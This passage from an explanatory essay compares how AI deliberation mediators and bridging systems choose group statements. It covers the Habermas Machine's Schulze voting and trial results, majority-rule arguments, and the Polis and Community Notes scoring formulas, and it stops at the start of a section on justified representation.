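Every formula in the family requires numbers that mean the same thing for different people. Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that preferences are "cardinal and comparable". Cardinal means that the gaps between scores are meaningful, so moving from 3 to 5 is as big an improvement as moving from 5 to 7. Comparable means that one person's 5 represents as much agreement as another's.

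The average and the minimum depend on this in different ways. Suppose the fourth person in the example is a harsh marker, whose scores should all be 5 points higher to match everyone else's. The divisive statement then scores 7, 7, 7 and 6, and the compromise 5, 5, 5 and 10. The averages are 6.75 and 6.25, so the divisive statement still leads by half a point. But the minimums are now 6 and 5, so the divisive statement replaces the compromise as the winner under the minimum rule.

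Or suppose the fourth person feels everything twice as strongly as the others, so that their scores should be 2 and 10 instead of 1 and 5. The averages become 5.75 and 6.25, and the average rule switches to the compromise. A designer who uses the average has to know how large a step on one person's scale is compared with a step on another's, and a designer who uses the minimum also has to know where each person's scale begins.

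Training a reward model does not supply this knowledge. The 2022 model learned only which of two statements a person would prefer. Adding 5 to all of one person's scores would leave those predictions unchanged, so the training data cannot show whether that person is generally less satisfied than the others. This may be another reason selecting for the least satisfied member helped that member so little, though Bakker and colleagues do not suggest it.

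People can sometimes compare two people's feelings. If a lower speed limit added half a minute to a driver's journey and spared a parent daily fear for a child, most people would say that the parent has more at stake. But they would say so because they know about the two lives, and a mediator has only a short paragraph from each person.

### How the Habermas Machine holds an election

Tessler and colleagues avoided the problem by using rankings. They trained the Habermas Machine on data from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions between them. Its generator and reward model are both versions of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model. The generator has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and, like its predecessor, learned from highly rated statements. The reward model has 1.4 billion parameters and learned from participants' rankings.

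The developers broke each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. The chance that a person prefers one statement to another depends on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means about a 73 percent chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring statement, and a gap of 2 means about 88 percent.

In the simulated election, each member's predicted ballot ranks the 16 candidates by these scores but does not record how far apart the scores are. The machine counts the ballots by the Schulze method.

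The method starts with head-to-head contests. For each pair of candidates, it counts how many ballots place one above the other. A candidate that beats every rival wins outright. The difficulty arises when majorities go round in a circle, as with these nine ballots:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method resolves this circle by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 6 to 3, while C beats A directly by only 5 to 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct victory of 7 to 2 is stronger than the chain from B to A through C, whose narrowest victory is 5 to 4. A therefore wins, even though five of the nine people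 prefer C to A. *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (Arora, Eppstein and Huynh) describes the method as making this comparison for every pair of candidates and needing a more complex procedure only for ties.

Any winner in this example disappoints some majority. *A new monotonic, clone-independent, reversal symmetric, and Condorcet-consistent single-winner election method* (Schulze, 2019) states that a good method should minimise the number of "overruled" voters. Choosing A overrules the five people who prefer C to A, while choosing B would overrule seven and C six. Minimising that number is a reasonable aim, but it is also a moral position, because it counts the people overruled and ignores how much each of them minds.

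The developers also had a practical reason for choosing the Schulze method. A language model asked for 16 statements may write several that are nearly the same. If each member voted for one favourite, supporters of a popular idea could split their votes among its versions and lose to a less popular idea that appeared only once. The Schulze method is "independent of clones", so adding copies of a candidate does not change which idea wins. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, gives resistance to strategic voting as a second reason.

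Rankings cannot show whether anybody likes the winner. If all 16 candidate statements are poor, the method still returns the one that beats the others, and the ballots look the same as if all 16 were excellent. Tessler and colleagues therefore asked participants separately how strongly they endorsed each statement.

### What the 2024 trials found

Most of the trials used groups of about five people in the UK, who discussed three questions in about an hour. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. These mediators received training and were promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent.

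The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' averaged 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the analysis allowed for length. A panel of 155 people who had not taken part judged that the machine captured the majority's view better than the human mediators did, but found no clear difference in how well the two included the minority's view.

Participants' own opinions also moved. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. Across three sets of groups totalling 1,692 people, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. There was no such change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

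That comparison group also skipped the stage of writing critiques, so the machine's statements were not the only difference. But groups with a human mediator skipped it too, and they converged similarly in rounds where the human's statement won. Something about mediation, by a person or a machine, seems to bring people together in a way that reading opinions does not. Most participants did not notice much movement in their views, and they reported no change in 60 percent of rounds.

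The majority side grew more often than the minority side, in 29 to 32 percent of rounds compared with 20 to 26 percent. A further trial was a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, all discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

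*The Deliberative Deficit (2026)* argues that such results could mean that participants engaged with opposing views and reasoned their way to common ground, or that the machine found wording everyone could put up with. We would expect high rankings in either case. The shifts in opinion somewhat favour the first reading, since wording that people merely tolerate gives them no reason to change their minds. But people also drift towards a position because their group holds it, and the trials cannot rule that out.

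To test whether the machine ignored minorities, Tessler and colleagues converted each opinion and group statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They used these numbers to place each text on a line from "no" to "yes" for each question. They then estimated how much the minority's opinions had contributed to the group statement's position on that line.

Minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average, and their weight in the first round of statements was 0.29, in proportion to their size. After participants had criticised the winning statement and the machine had revised it, the minority's weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues think the minority objected because the first statement appealed to the majority, and that the revision took those objections into account.

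The measure is fairly rough, since an opinion's position on the line accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed with the proposal. The rise is still interesting because a majority vote selected both the first statements and the revised ones. If the explanation is right, minorities gained extra influence because they could object in writing and the generator worked their objections into the new candidate statements, not because of how the machine counted ballots.

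### What has followed

All of these results come from a model that is now very old, so the 56 percent figure is a poor guide to how a mediator built on a current model would compare with a human. Tessler and colleagues also prompted one newer model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to predict participants' rankings, and it did worse than the small reward model they had trained for the purpose, but that comparison is also from 2024.

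Later researchers have changed the objective or reused the old one in new settings. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) returns to the minimum rule, but applies it while the text is being written. Its program prompts a language model with each member's opinion in turn and treats the probability the model gives to the next piece of text as a sign of that member's approval. It then explores several continuations and keeps those for which the least satisfied member's estimated approval is highest.

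Blair and Larson measured how unlikely the finished statement was according to the model, given the least satisfied member's opinion, so lower scores are better. Their best method scored 2.9 on average, a prompted version of the Habermas Machine scored 9.7, and the original machine's statements scored 15.7. They note that the last figure is probably high in part because a different model wrote those statements. The test also covers only three questions and uses the same measure that their method was built to optimise. No participants rated the statements, so it is unclear whether the least satisfied person would be any happier.

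*Habermolt* keeps the Schulze method but has AI agents write and rank statements on behalf of absent users. Its developers compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions, with two language models as judges. The Schulze winners came out as the most representative but were also vague. The judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Winners chosen from the same rankings by another counting method scored almost the same, at 2.3 and 1.6.

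A model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 for usefulness, and the developers conclude that there is a trade-off between representativeness and usefulness. Their evidence is mixed, because one judge found the specific statements much less representative than a plain summary and the other found them much more representative.

Maximising endorsement could plausibly favour vague statements, because every concrete detail gives somebody a reason to rank a statement lower. A vague statement such as "We should make our streets safer" will offend nobody. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that maximising endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements, although they did not see this in groups of five.

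### The case for majority rule

The best-known formal argument for majority rule comes from the mathematician Kenneth May, who proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, which may be a tie. It must treat all voters alike, so that swapping two people's ballots changes nothing. It must treat both options alike, so that if everybody reversed their vote, the result would reverse. And it must respond to support, so that if the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins.

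If the rule treats all voters alike, only the number of votes for each option can matter. Suppose the numbers are equal. If everyone reversed their vote, the numbers would still be equal, so the result would have to stay the same. But it would also have to reverse, so it must be a tie. If one voter then moves towards an option, that option wins, and it keeps winning as it gains more support. This proves that the option with more votes always wins, which is majority rule.

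Each condition has some moral appeal. Treating voters alike rules out giving experts or landowners extra votes. Treating options alike rules out requiring a two-thirds majority for change, which favours people who are happy with the status quo. A mediator that published a statement only when everyone agreed would likewise favour anyone who preferred no statement.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority rule as a way of respecting persons. People disagree in good faith about what their community should do, and a majority vote gives each person's view as much weight as it can have without giving anyone else's less. Nobody has to prove that their opinion is wise or deeply felt before it counts. On this argument, the Habermas Machine is right to ignore the strength of preferences, because people who feel strongly are owed no more say than anyone else.

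May's theorem, however, covers only two options, and the Habermas Machine chooses among 16. With three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and several rules, including the Schulze method, have a fair claim to be the natural extension of majority rule. The theorem also takes the options as given, whereas the Habermas Machine's generator produces them.

### Permanent losers and strong feelings

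Majority rule is easiest to accept when everybody loses sometimes. If five people's views on each question were as independent as coin tosses, each person would be on the winning side about 69 percent of the time and would lose three votes in a row only about 3 percent of the time. But people's opinions on different questions are usually correlated. In a town where three residents in five drive everywhere, the rest may lose on the speed limit, then on parking, then on the bus lane. Their votes count equally each time, but the outcomes are the same as if they had no vote.

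The legal scholar Lani Guinier argued that a majority which always wins has no fair claim to all the power, and that groups should sometimes take turns. The Habermas Machine's selection rule cannot arrange turns, because it counts the ballots on each question separately and keeps no record of who lost the previous one.

Averaging does not solve the problem either. If the same person gives the 1 in every set of 7, 7, 7 and 1, the average will go against that person every time. Blair and Larson examined this in a simulation. They asked whether any part of a group would reject the text with the highest total score in favour of a chance at its own choice, with a probability equal to its share of the group, and nothing otherwise. A quarter of the group, for instance, would get a one in four chance. The more polarised the voters were, the more some of them stood to gain from the gamble. The voters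 were only random numbers, but the simulation shows that a text with a high total score can still offer some of the group very little.

Average ratings reflect how strongly people feel, but majority votes do not. Suppose three people rate one statement 6 and a fourth rates it 1, while all four rate the alternative 5. The first statement averages 4.75 and the alternative 5, so an averaging rule picks the alternative, which protects the minority in this case. A majority rule picks the first statement by three votes to one, even though the three prefer it only slightly and the fourth strongly dislikes it.

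That protection also rewards exaggeration. If the fourth person thought the first statement deserved a 3, its average would be 5.25 and it would win. By giving it a 1 instead, that person can make it lose. In a ranked vote between the same two statements, exaggerating would achieve nothing. Strategic voting is still possible when there are more than two statements, and Tessler and colleagues warn that people who use a mediator repeatedly may learn to manipulate it.

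### Is the Schulze method the wrong rule for common ground?

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* criticises the Habermas Machine's rule, the Schulze method, as "inherently majoritarian". The criticism is based on two properties of the method. If one statement beats every other head to head, it wins, even if each victory is by a single vote. And if more than half of the voters rank one set of statements above all the rest, the winner comes from that set, however the other voters rank the statements. In the example of the hundred people, the method would choose S1, which 52 people rank first and the other 48 rank last.

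The paper accepts that minorities had some influence in the 2024 trials, but only on average. A weight of 0.36 across hundreds of discussions does not guarantee any influence to the two people who are outvoted in a particular one. The paper favours a rule that gives every minority a guaranteed power, proportional to its size, to block statements.

It also questions whether independence of clones is a virtue. If a language model writes 99 neutral statements, which everyone regards as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority, the Schulze method selects the insult whenever a slight majority prefers it, and the 99 alternatives count for no more than one would. The paper argues that the insult's rarity is a sign that it is a fringe position, and that a good rule should take this into account. But how often a model repeats an idea may reflect its training more than anyone's opinion, and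 the paper accepts that its approach works only if people find the model's mix of statements broadly acceptable. Independence of clones also protects only against copies that every voter treats alike, so near-copies can still change the result.

The charge of majoritarianism is correct, but whether it is a criticism depends on what the statement is for. Somebody persuaded by May and Waldron will accept a majority choosing the text, provided that its readers know a majority chose it. But DeepMind's researchers present the result as common ground, and a text that 52 people chose by outvoting 48 others is not common ground between the two groups.

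In January 2026, before this criticism appeared, Tessler and colleagues made a point that could serve as a reply. They described the voting rule as a "transparent lever" that designers can adjust, for example to amplify minority voices. This is true of the software, since designers could replace the Schulze method without retraining either model.

It is unclear how much changing the aggregation rule would achieve. Even when Bakker and colleagues replaced the average with the minimum in a similar rule, participants' ratings showed no benefit to the least satisfied member. A new rule would also depend on ballots that the reward model predicts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If the model mispredicts those people's ballots, a rule that gives them more weight will amplify views they do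 not hold.

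## What does bridging across groups assume?

In March 2022 Twitter, now X, changed the objective of its fact-checking system, Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes for helpfulness. A majority rule used to decide which notes counted as helpful. Since the change, a note has needed helpful ratings from enough people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Meta has since modelled its own programme on X's (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo 2025, *Community Notes*).

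The new rule is a form of bridging. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) gives the best-known rationale for it. Social media platforms mostly rank posts by the clicks, likes and comments they are likely to attract. Inflammatory posts attract many of these, so people who want attention have a reason to be divisive. Ovadya and Thorburn want rankings to reward bridging instead, to increase "mutual understanding and trust across divides". They stress that this does not mean ending conflict or moving everyone to the centre.

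Software cannot observe trust, so designers need a measurable proxy for it. According to Ovadya and Thorburn, the most promising is "diverse approval", which means that people who would normally disagree approve of the same item. Readers may reconsider a claim if someone from the other side vouches for it. But Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that evidence for this proxy is limited, and two people can approve the same sentence without coming to trust each other more.

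Their argument is also mainly about what deserves attention. Presenting the most bridging statement as the group's view, as a mediator might, further assumes that approval across divides makes it legitimate to treat a statement as everyone's view.

### How three systems score a statement

Polis sorts its participants into opinion groups, whose members tend to vote alike. The nonprofit behind it gives the scoring formula in the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a comment:

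(number who agreed + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 prevent division by zero and set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted.

Suppose there are two groups of 98 people and one group of 8, and everybody votes. A comment that both large groups support unanimously and the small group unanimously opposes scores 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.1. A comment that three-quarters of each group support scores about 0.4. The opposition of 8 people outweighs the unanimous support of 196. The Computational Democracy Project intends this as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

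Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, instead scored statements by their lowest approval rate, as in the example of the hundred people. They used the platform Remesh, with groups that the organisers had named in advance. In symbols, the score of statement s is

min a(s, G), taken over all groups G

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with s.

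The two formulas can disagree about which statement is more bridging. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) consider two groups that make up 70 and 30 percent of the participants, and a statement that 60 percent of all participants approve. With 100 participants, the minimum rule gives the highest score when 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 approve, which is 60 percent of each group. Multiplying the approval rates gives the highest score when 30 people from each group approve, which is all of the smaller group but only 43 percent of the larger one.

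This is because the product of the rates grows with the number of pairs of supporters from opposite groups. Thirty supporters on each side make 900 such pairs, while 42 and 18 make 756. So for a given total number of supporters, the minimum rule gives the highest score when equal percentages of each group agree, and the Polis rule, apart from its small adjustments, does so when equal numbers agree.

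Community Notes has no list of groups. It fits an equation to all the ratings, which Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out along with the rest of the system:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i(rater) is how generous the rater generally is, and i(note) is how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The two f terms are the positions of the rater and the note on a line, which the system works out from who rates alike. Their product is positive and raises the predicted rating when rater and note are on the same side of zero, and is negative and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. X decides what to publish mainly by i(note), which leaves out the support that a shared viewpoint can explain.

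For example, suppose that the first two terms add up to 0.5 for everyone, and that the system has placed 90 raters at +1 and 10 at −1. All 90 rate a note as helpful, which counts as 1, and all 10 rate it as unhelpful, which counts as 0. The equation fits these ratings exactly when i(note) is 0 and f(note) is 0.5. A different note averages 0.8 in both groups, so its i(note) is 0.3 and its f(note) is 0. The partisan note has the higher average rating, at 0.9, but the other note has the higher helpfulness score. The real system penalises large values and applies other checks, so its numbers would differ, but it can also score a note lower despite a higher average rating.

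### When fewer supporters win

Revel and Pénigaud illustrate the minimum rule with two statements. Assuming the two parties are the same size, the figures are as follows.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Lowest approval | Product | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.08 | 45% |
| Statement B | 30% | 35% | 30% | 0.105 | 32.5% |

B wins under both ways of combining the approval rates, although A has more supporters. If each party has 100 people, 90 people support A and 65 support B.

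This choice assumes that agreement across a divide gives a statement a more legitimate claim to speak for everyone than a larger number of supporters would. It also assumes that groups should count equally, whatever their size. There is a case for each assumption. Republicans have good reason to regard A as the Democrats' statement, and a minority that loses every majority vote might accept a rule that lets nothing win without its support.

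But the assumptions conflict with the case for majority rule. One condition of May's theorem is that swapping two people's ballots doesn't change the result, but with named groups it can change the result a great deal if the two people belong to different groups. One person's vote moves the approval rate by 10 percentage points in a group of 10, and by about 1 in a group of 90. Someone who thinks a democracy owes equal weight to persons, rather than to groups, will find this hard to accept.

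B is also a strange kind of common ground, since most people in each party do not approve of it. In an extreme example from Revel and Pénigaud, 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats each vote with their own party on everything, except that one Republican and one Democrat agree on a couple of issues. The statements those two agree on would count as bridging, and therefore as representative, with the support of two people out of 200.

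The example works for the minimum rule, because 1 percent approval in both parties beats 100 percent in one and none in the other. The full Polis formula reverses this result because of the 1 and 2 it adds to adjust for missing votes. The statement that two people support then scores about 0.0004, while one that all the Democrats and no Republicans support scores about 0.01. A more direct remedy is to require a minimum level of approval in every group, as Konya and colleagues did when they selected statements.

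### Overlapping consensus and power-sharing

Bridging resembles Rawls's overlapping consensus, but that idea supports it only in part. In an overlapping consensus, people accept shared principles for moral reasons of their own. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it is useful to them. An approval matrix cannot be used to distinguish the two, because it records approval but not the reasons for it. Two residents might both approve a one-year trial of a 20 mph limit, one because she thinks it fair and the other because he expects it to fail and settle the matter. Rawls was also concerned with the basic principles of a constitution, and he wanted agreement among reasonable outlooks, whose holders are willing to cooperate with others on fair terms. A clustering program does not separate reasonable outlooks from unreasonable ones.

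Bridging is closer to power-sharing. The political scientist Arend Lijphart argued that deeply divided societies can remain democratic if leaders of all the main communities govern together and each community can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests. In the Northern Ireland Assembly, certain decisions need an overall majority and the votes of at least 40 percent of unionists and 40 percent of nationalists. This test adds a majority rule to a minimum rule, and both of Revel and Pénigaud's statements would fail it.

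Defenders of such arrangements usually argue that without them, a community that expects to lose every vote may leave the state or take up arms. Critics reply that power-sharing hardens the divisions it is meant to manage, because politicians gain office by speaking for one community, and that vetoes lead to deadlock. Northern Ireland's government has collapsed several times after one side withdrew. The defence also applies to bridging when the groups are lasting communities that have to live together, but it is much weaker when the groups are clusters that a program found in a week of votes on a topic such as electric scooters.

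### Common ground between peacebuilders

The dialogues that Konya and colleagues ran between April and July 2024 fit the defence well. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war in Gaza. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue.

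In each dialogue, participants wrote statements and voted on a sample of other people's, and software inferred the missing votes. The organisers picked bridging statements using both the minimum rule and the Community Notes equation. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then merged repeated ideas and wrote clearer versions, which people from each side reviewed. All participants then voted on all the resulting texts, so the reported approval rates are based entirely on actual votes.

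The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 percent agreement on every side. The demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages ranked first. Five messages to residents of the region each had at least 84 percent agreement on every side. The message with the lowest figure took a substantive position, calling for an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion.

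Konya and colleagues expected more people from one side than the other and did not want to turn anyone away. They gave the sides equal influence to assure each that the other could not sway the result. The same problem can arise in a town consultation. If a motoring club emails its members, and 400 drivers and 40 parents respond, the totals mostly reflect the email.

This is a good argument against simply counting whoever participates, but it doesn't justify giving groups equal weight. Pollsters correct for uneven turnout by weighting each group according to its share of the population, which would still give a small group little influence. To justify equal weight for a group that makes up a tenth of the population, a designer needs something like the argument for power-sharing, that neither group should be able to outvote the other on the terms of living together.

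The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, and Konya and colleagues warn against reading the results as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general. Their study also had no comparison process. A statement with at least 84 percent agreement on every side has at least 84 percent overall, so a rule based only on overall agreement might have chosen many of the same statements. In a case like this, bridging may mostly serve to assure participants, before they know any results, that a statement needs support from every side to be chosen.

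### Who draws the groups?

Konya and colleagues treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side, alongside Israelis and Palestinians, because members of this group may not fully identify with either side and a two-group division might have marginalised them. This meant that no statement could score well without their approval. The decision seems right, but it determined who held a veto, and the organisers made it before the joint dialogue began.

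The choice of groups can determine which statement wins even when nobody changes their vote. Suppose 100 residents vote on two statements. Half of them drive, and half are under 40.

| | Drivers (50) | Non-drivers (50) | Under 40 (50) | 40 and over (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement M | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Statement N | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the council groups people by how they travel, N wins because its lowest approval in any group is 40 percent, while M's is 20 percent. If it groups them by age, M wins by 50 percent to 40. An official could therefore change the winner by changing the grouping, without altering any ballots.

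Using every possible group at once does not solve the problem, because adding a group protects its members but makes it harder for any statement to pass. Konya and colleagues point out that with many divisions, such as age, gender and religiosity, a statement that bridges the most important divide can fail because of low predicted approval in one small subgroup, and that prediction may be wrong. They therefore also accepted statements that did well on the Community Notes equation.

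Polis derives its groups from the votes. It compresses each person's votes into a position on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering program divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that fits best. No official picks the categories, which removes one opportunity for manipulation. But the Computational Democracy Project warns that scores can vary a lot depending on the groups, and therefore on the clustering method.

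Blair and colleagues propose averaging how well a statement bridges many divisions among participants, instead of relying on a single one. Each of the other comments defines a division between the participants who approve it and those who do not. In one version, a statement's score depends on how often pairs of its supporters disagree about other comments. In tests on data from Polis and from French presidential elections, these scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than the scores Polis uses.

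They also prove that any bridging score must have this averaging form if it meets three conditions. Two are mild, requiring that the score stay the same when voters are renamed or the whole electorate is duplicated. The third requires that the score for two sets of comments combined be the average of their separate scores, weighted by the number of comments in each. This third condition lets whoever posts the most comments, rather than the designer, determine how the groups are drawn. If people post thirty comments about parking and one about the speed limit, the divide over parking counts about thirty times as much.

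Some people belong to none of the groups. Under Bosnia and Herzegovina's power-sharing constitution, the three members of the presidency must be a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, therefore could not stand, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. A mediator with named groups can exclude people less visibly, by leaving their votes out of every group's approval rate. Polis avoids this by assigning each participant to the nearest cluster, but a person with an unusual combination of views then becomes a small dissenting fraction of a group they have little in common with.

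A community can also be too small to take part effectively. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X published 7.8 percent of them, compared with 10.9 percent overall. The gap in publication disappeared once they adjusted for the number of ratings. The rule treated Greek notes much like others, but they often had too few raters to show agreement across groups.

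### What a single line leaves out

Community Notes places everyone on one line, so it can recognise only one kind of divide. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by refitting the system's basic equation to 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes. The main line seemed to separate left from right. Adding a second line reduced the typical error in predicting ratings they had held back by 6 percent, while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3 percent.

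They interpret the second line, which is largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news, though they had no direct measure of anyone's trust. Notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on this line, but it reflects more than topic. Raters' positions on two lines, estimated without any COVID or Ukraine notes, predicted ratings of those notes much better than their positions on one line.

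This affects which notes X publishes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically, X published 71.5 percent of those closest to neutral on the second line and 11.7 percent of those furthest from neutral. A conservative and a progressive who both trust health agencies may bridge a political divide by agreeing that a vaccine note is helpful, but raters who distrust the agencies reject it.

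Andreou and Sirivianos point out that these notes also have low helpfulness scores when the equation includes both lines, so adding a second line would not be enough for the current rule to include them. Some may simply be less helpful, in which case leaving them out is not a fault. Requiring agreement along both lines would be stricter than the present rule, and requiring it along either would be more lenient. The number of lines, like the number of sides in the peacebuilders' dialogue, determines which disagreements a statement has to overcome.

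Publication rates also differ widely by topic. X published 27.2 percent of notes about scams, but 9 percent of those about COVID and vaccines, 7.4 percent about elections, 6.7 percent about immigration and 6.3 percent about Israel and Gaza. These figures are rough, because Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by English keywords and could classify only about a fifth of them. Bridging should produce this pattern, since nearly everyone dislikes scams, but it means the system is least likely to publish corrections on the most contested subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos cite work by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who compared Community Notes with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and concluded that it moderates polarising content too little around elections.

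### Vagueness and the status quo

Like maximising endorsement, bridging may favour vague statements. Konya and colleagues warn of a "natural bias towards anodyne statements", which may not be concrete enough to serve as the basis for a peace agreement. Ovadya and Thorburn similarly worry that bridging could favour cat videos, which appeal to all parties but don't improve political debate.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea, that ambiguous statements win wider support because each side can read them its own way. Raters judged whether a policy permits or prohibits particular cases. If a share x of the verdicts on a case is "permitted", the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when the verdicts split evenly. A policy's ambiguity is the average disagreement across cases.

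Dong and colleagues applied this to four Polis consultations, one on Uber in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, and compared each statement's ambiguity with its lowest approval rate in the two opinion groups. More ambiguous statements did not reliably bridge better in any of the four, and in the consultation on energy they tended to do worse. As the Habermas Machine's statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly, while the number who disagreed hardly changed. Dong and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous proposal may fail to reassure either side about what it would mean in practice.

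This is useful evidence against a common assumption, but much of the worry remains. The raters were language models, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's on the one set of policies that people also rated. The study also measured ambiguity, which is different from blandness. "The council should mend the broken street lamp" is clear and offends nobody, but it doesn't address the speed limit. And the people who posted on Polis were not all trying to get the highest bridging score. If a language model writes hundreds of candidates and a rule selects from them, the candidates may include bland statements that no participant would have bothered to post.

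Whether bridging is biased towards the status quo depends on what happens when no statement wins approval across groups. If the mediator only ranks statements, "keep the 30 mph limit" has to win approval in every group like any other proposal, so it has no advantage. If the mediator only publishes statements that reach a certain level of approval, the existing limit stays when none do, so people who prefer it only have to withhold approval from the alternatives. Community Notes works the second way, since a misleading post stays uncorrected until a note reaches the required approval.

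Each side can also withdraw its support later, and so veto a published note whatever its quality. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examines notes that appeared and then disappeared. Leaving out ratings from people with dissimilar viewpoints raised the estimated helpfulness of these notes more than that of notes that stayed up. The study offers two explanations: disagreement across viewpoints may be weeding out poor notes, or raters may be voting for ideological reasons or in coordination to bring notes down.

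Some conflicts should be settled before both sides agree. Ovadya and Thorburn mention the arguments that conflict can drive social change and that some divides should not be bridged. In a town in the American South in 1955, with Black and white residents as the two groups, a bridging rule would probably have blocked a statement in favour of segregation, which a white majority could have passed. It would probably also have blocked a statement against segregation, and segregation would have continued.

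### Is bridging neutral between viewpoints?

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) defends bridging as an even-handed way to correct misinformation. The paper compares it with the Fairness Doctrine, an American rule that required broadcasters to present contrasting views on public issues. Officials had to judge what counted as fair coverage in each dispute, which proved almost impossible. A bridging algorithm, by contrast, is in place before a dispute begins, and users' ratings decide the outcome, so the platform has less room to take sides.

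They also argue that bridging picks out the corrections that work. Suppose one group tends to believe a false claim and another tends to reject it. A reply that only the believers like probably doesn't correct the claim, and a reply that only the sceptics like won't change the believers' minds. A reply that both groups approve of is likely to correct the claim and persuade the believers. This argument is persuasive for factual claims, but it gives less support to using bridging to find a group's view on what to do, where there may be no error to correct.

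The claim of even-handedness is true in a limited sense. The Community Notes equation doesn't use the text of a note, and it would give the same result if left-wing and right-wing raters and notes were swapped. But it favors people near the middle of the line, whose preferred notes can bridge easily, over people at the ends, whose preferred notes rarely can. It also doesn't treat all divides alike, as the second line in the ratings shows. *Computing Consensus* (2026) makes a broader criticism of the makers of Polis, arguing that technologists who claim they can save democracy are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. Someone who sees politics as a struggle between opposed interests would not accept that the statements with the widest appeal are the most worth finding.

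Ovadya and Thorburn raise the opposite concern, that bridging may be too neutral. People on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and a statement expressing it could score very well if the minority is not one of the groups being bridged. They suggest that designers may need to limit which kinds of bridging they encourage. Somebody would then have to judge the content of statements, the discretion Peng and Grimmelmann hoped to take away from platforms.

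## What does proportional coverage assume?

A mediator built for proportional coverage publishes a slate of texts that represents every large enough opinion group, rather than one text that suits everybody. Larger groups are entitled to more of the slate, whereas bridging by lowest approval rate gives a group of 14 the same power as a group of 52.

Proportional coverage comes from research on committee elections, in which voters choose several winners at once. As *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) summarizes it, the outcome must represent every sufficiently large set of voters with "sufficiently cohesive preferences". Researchers have defined "large" and "cohesive" in several ways, and some definitions accept slates that others reject.

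### Justified representation

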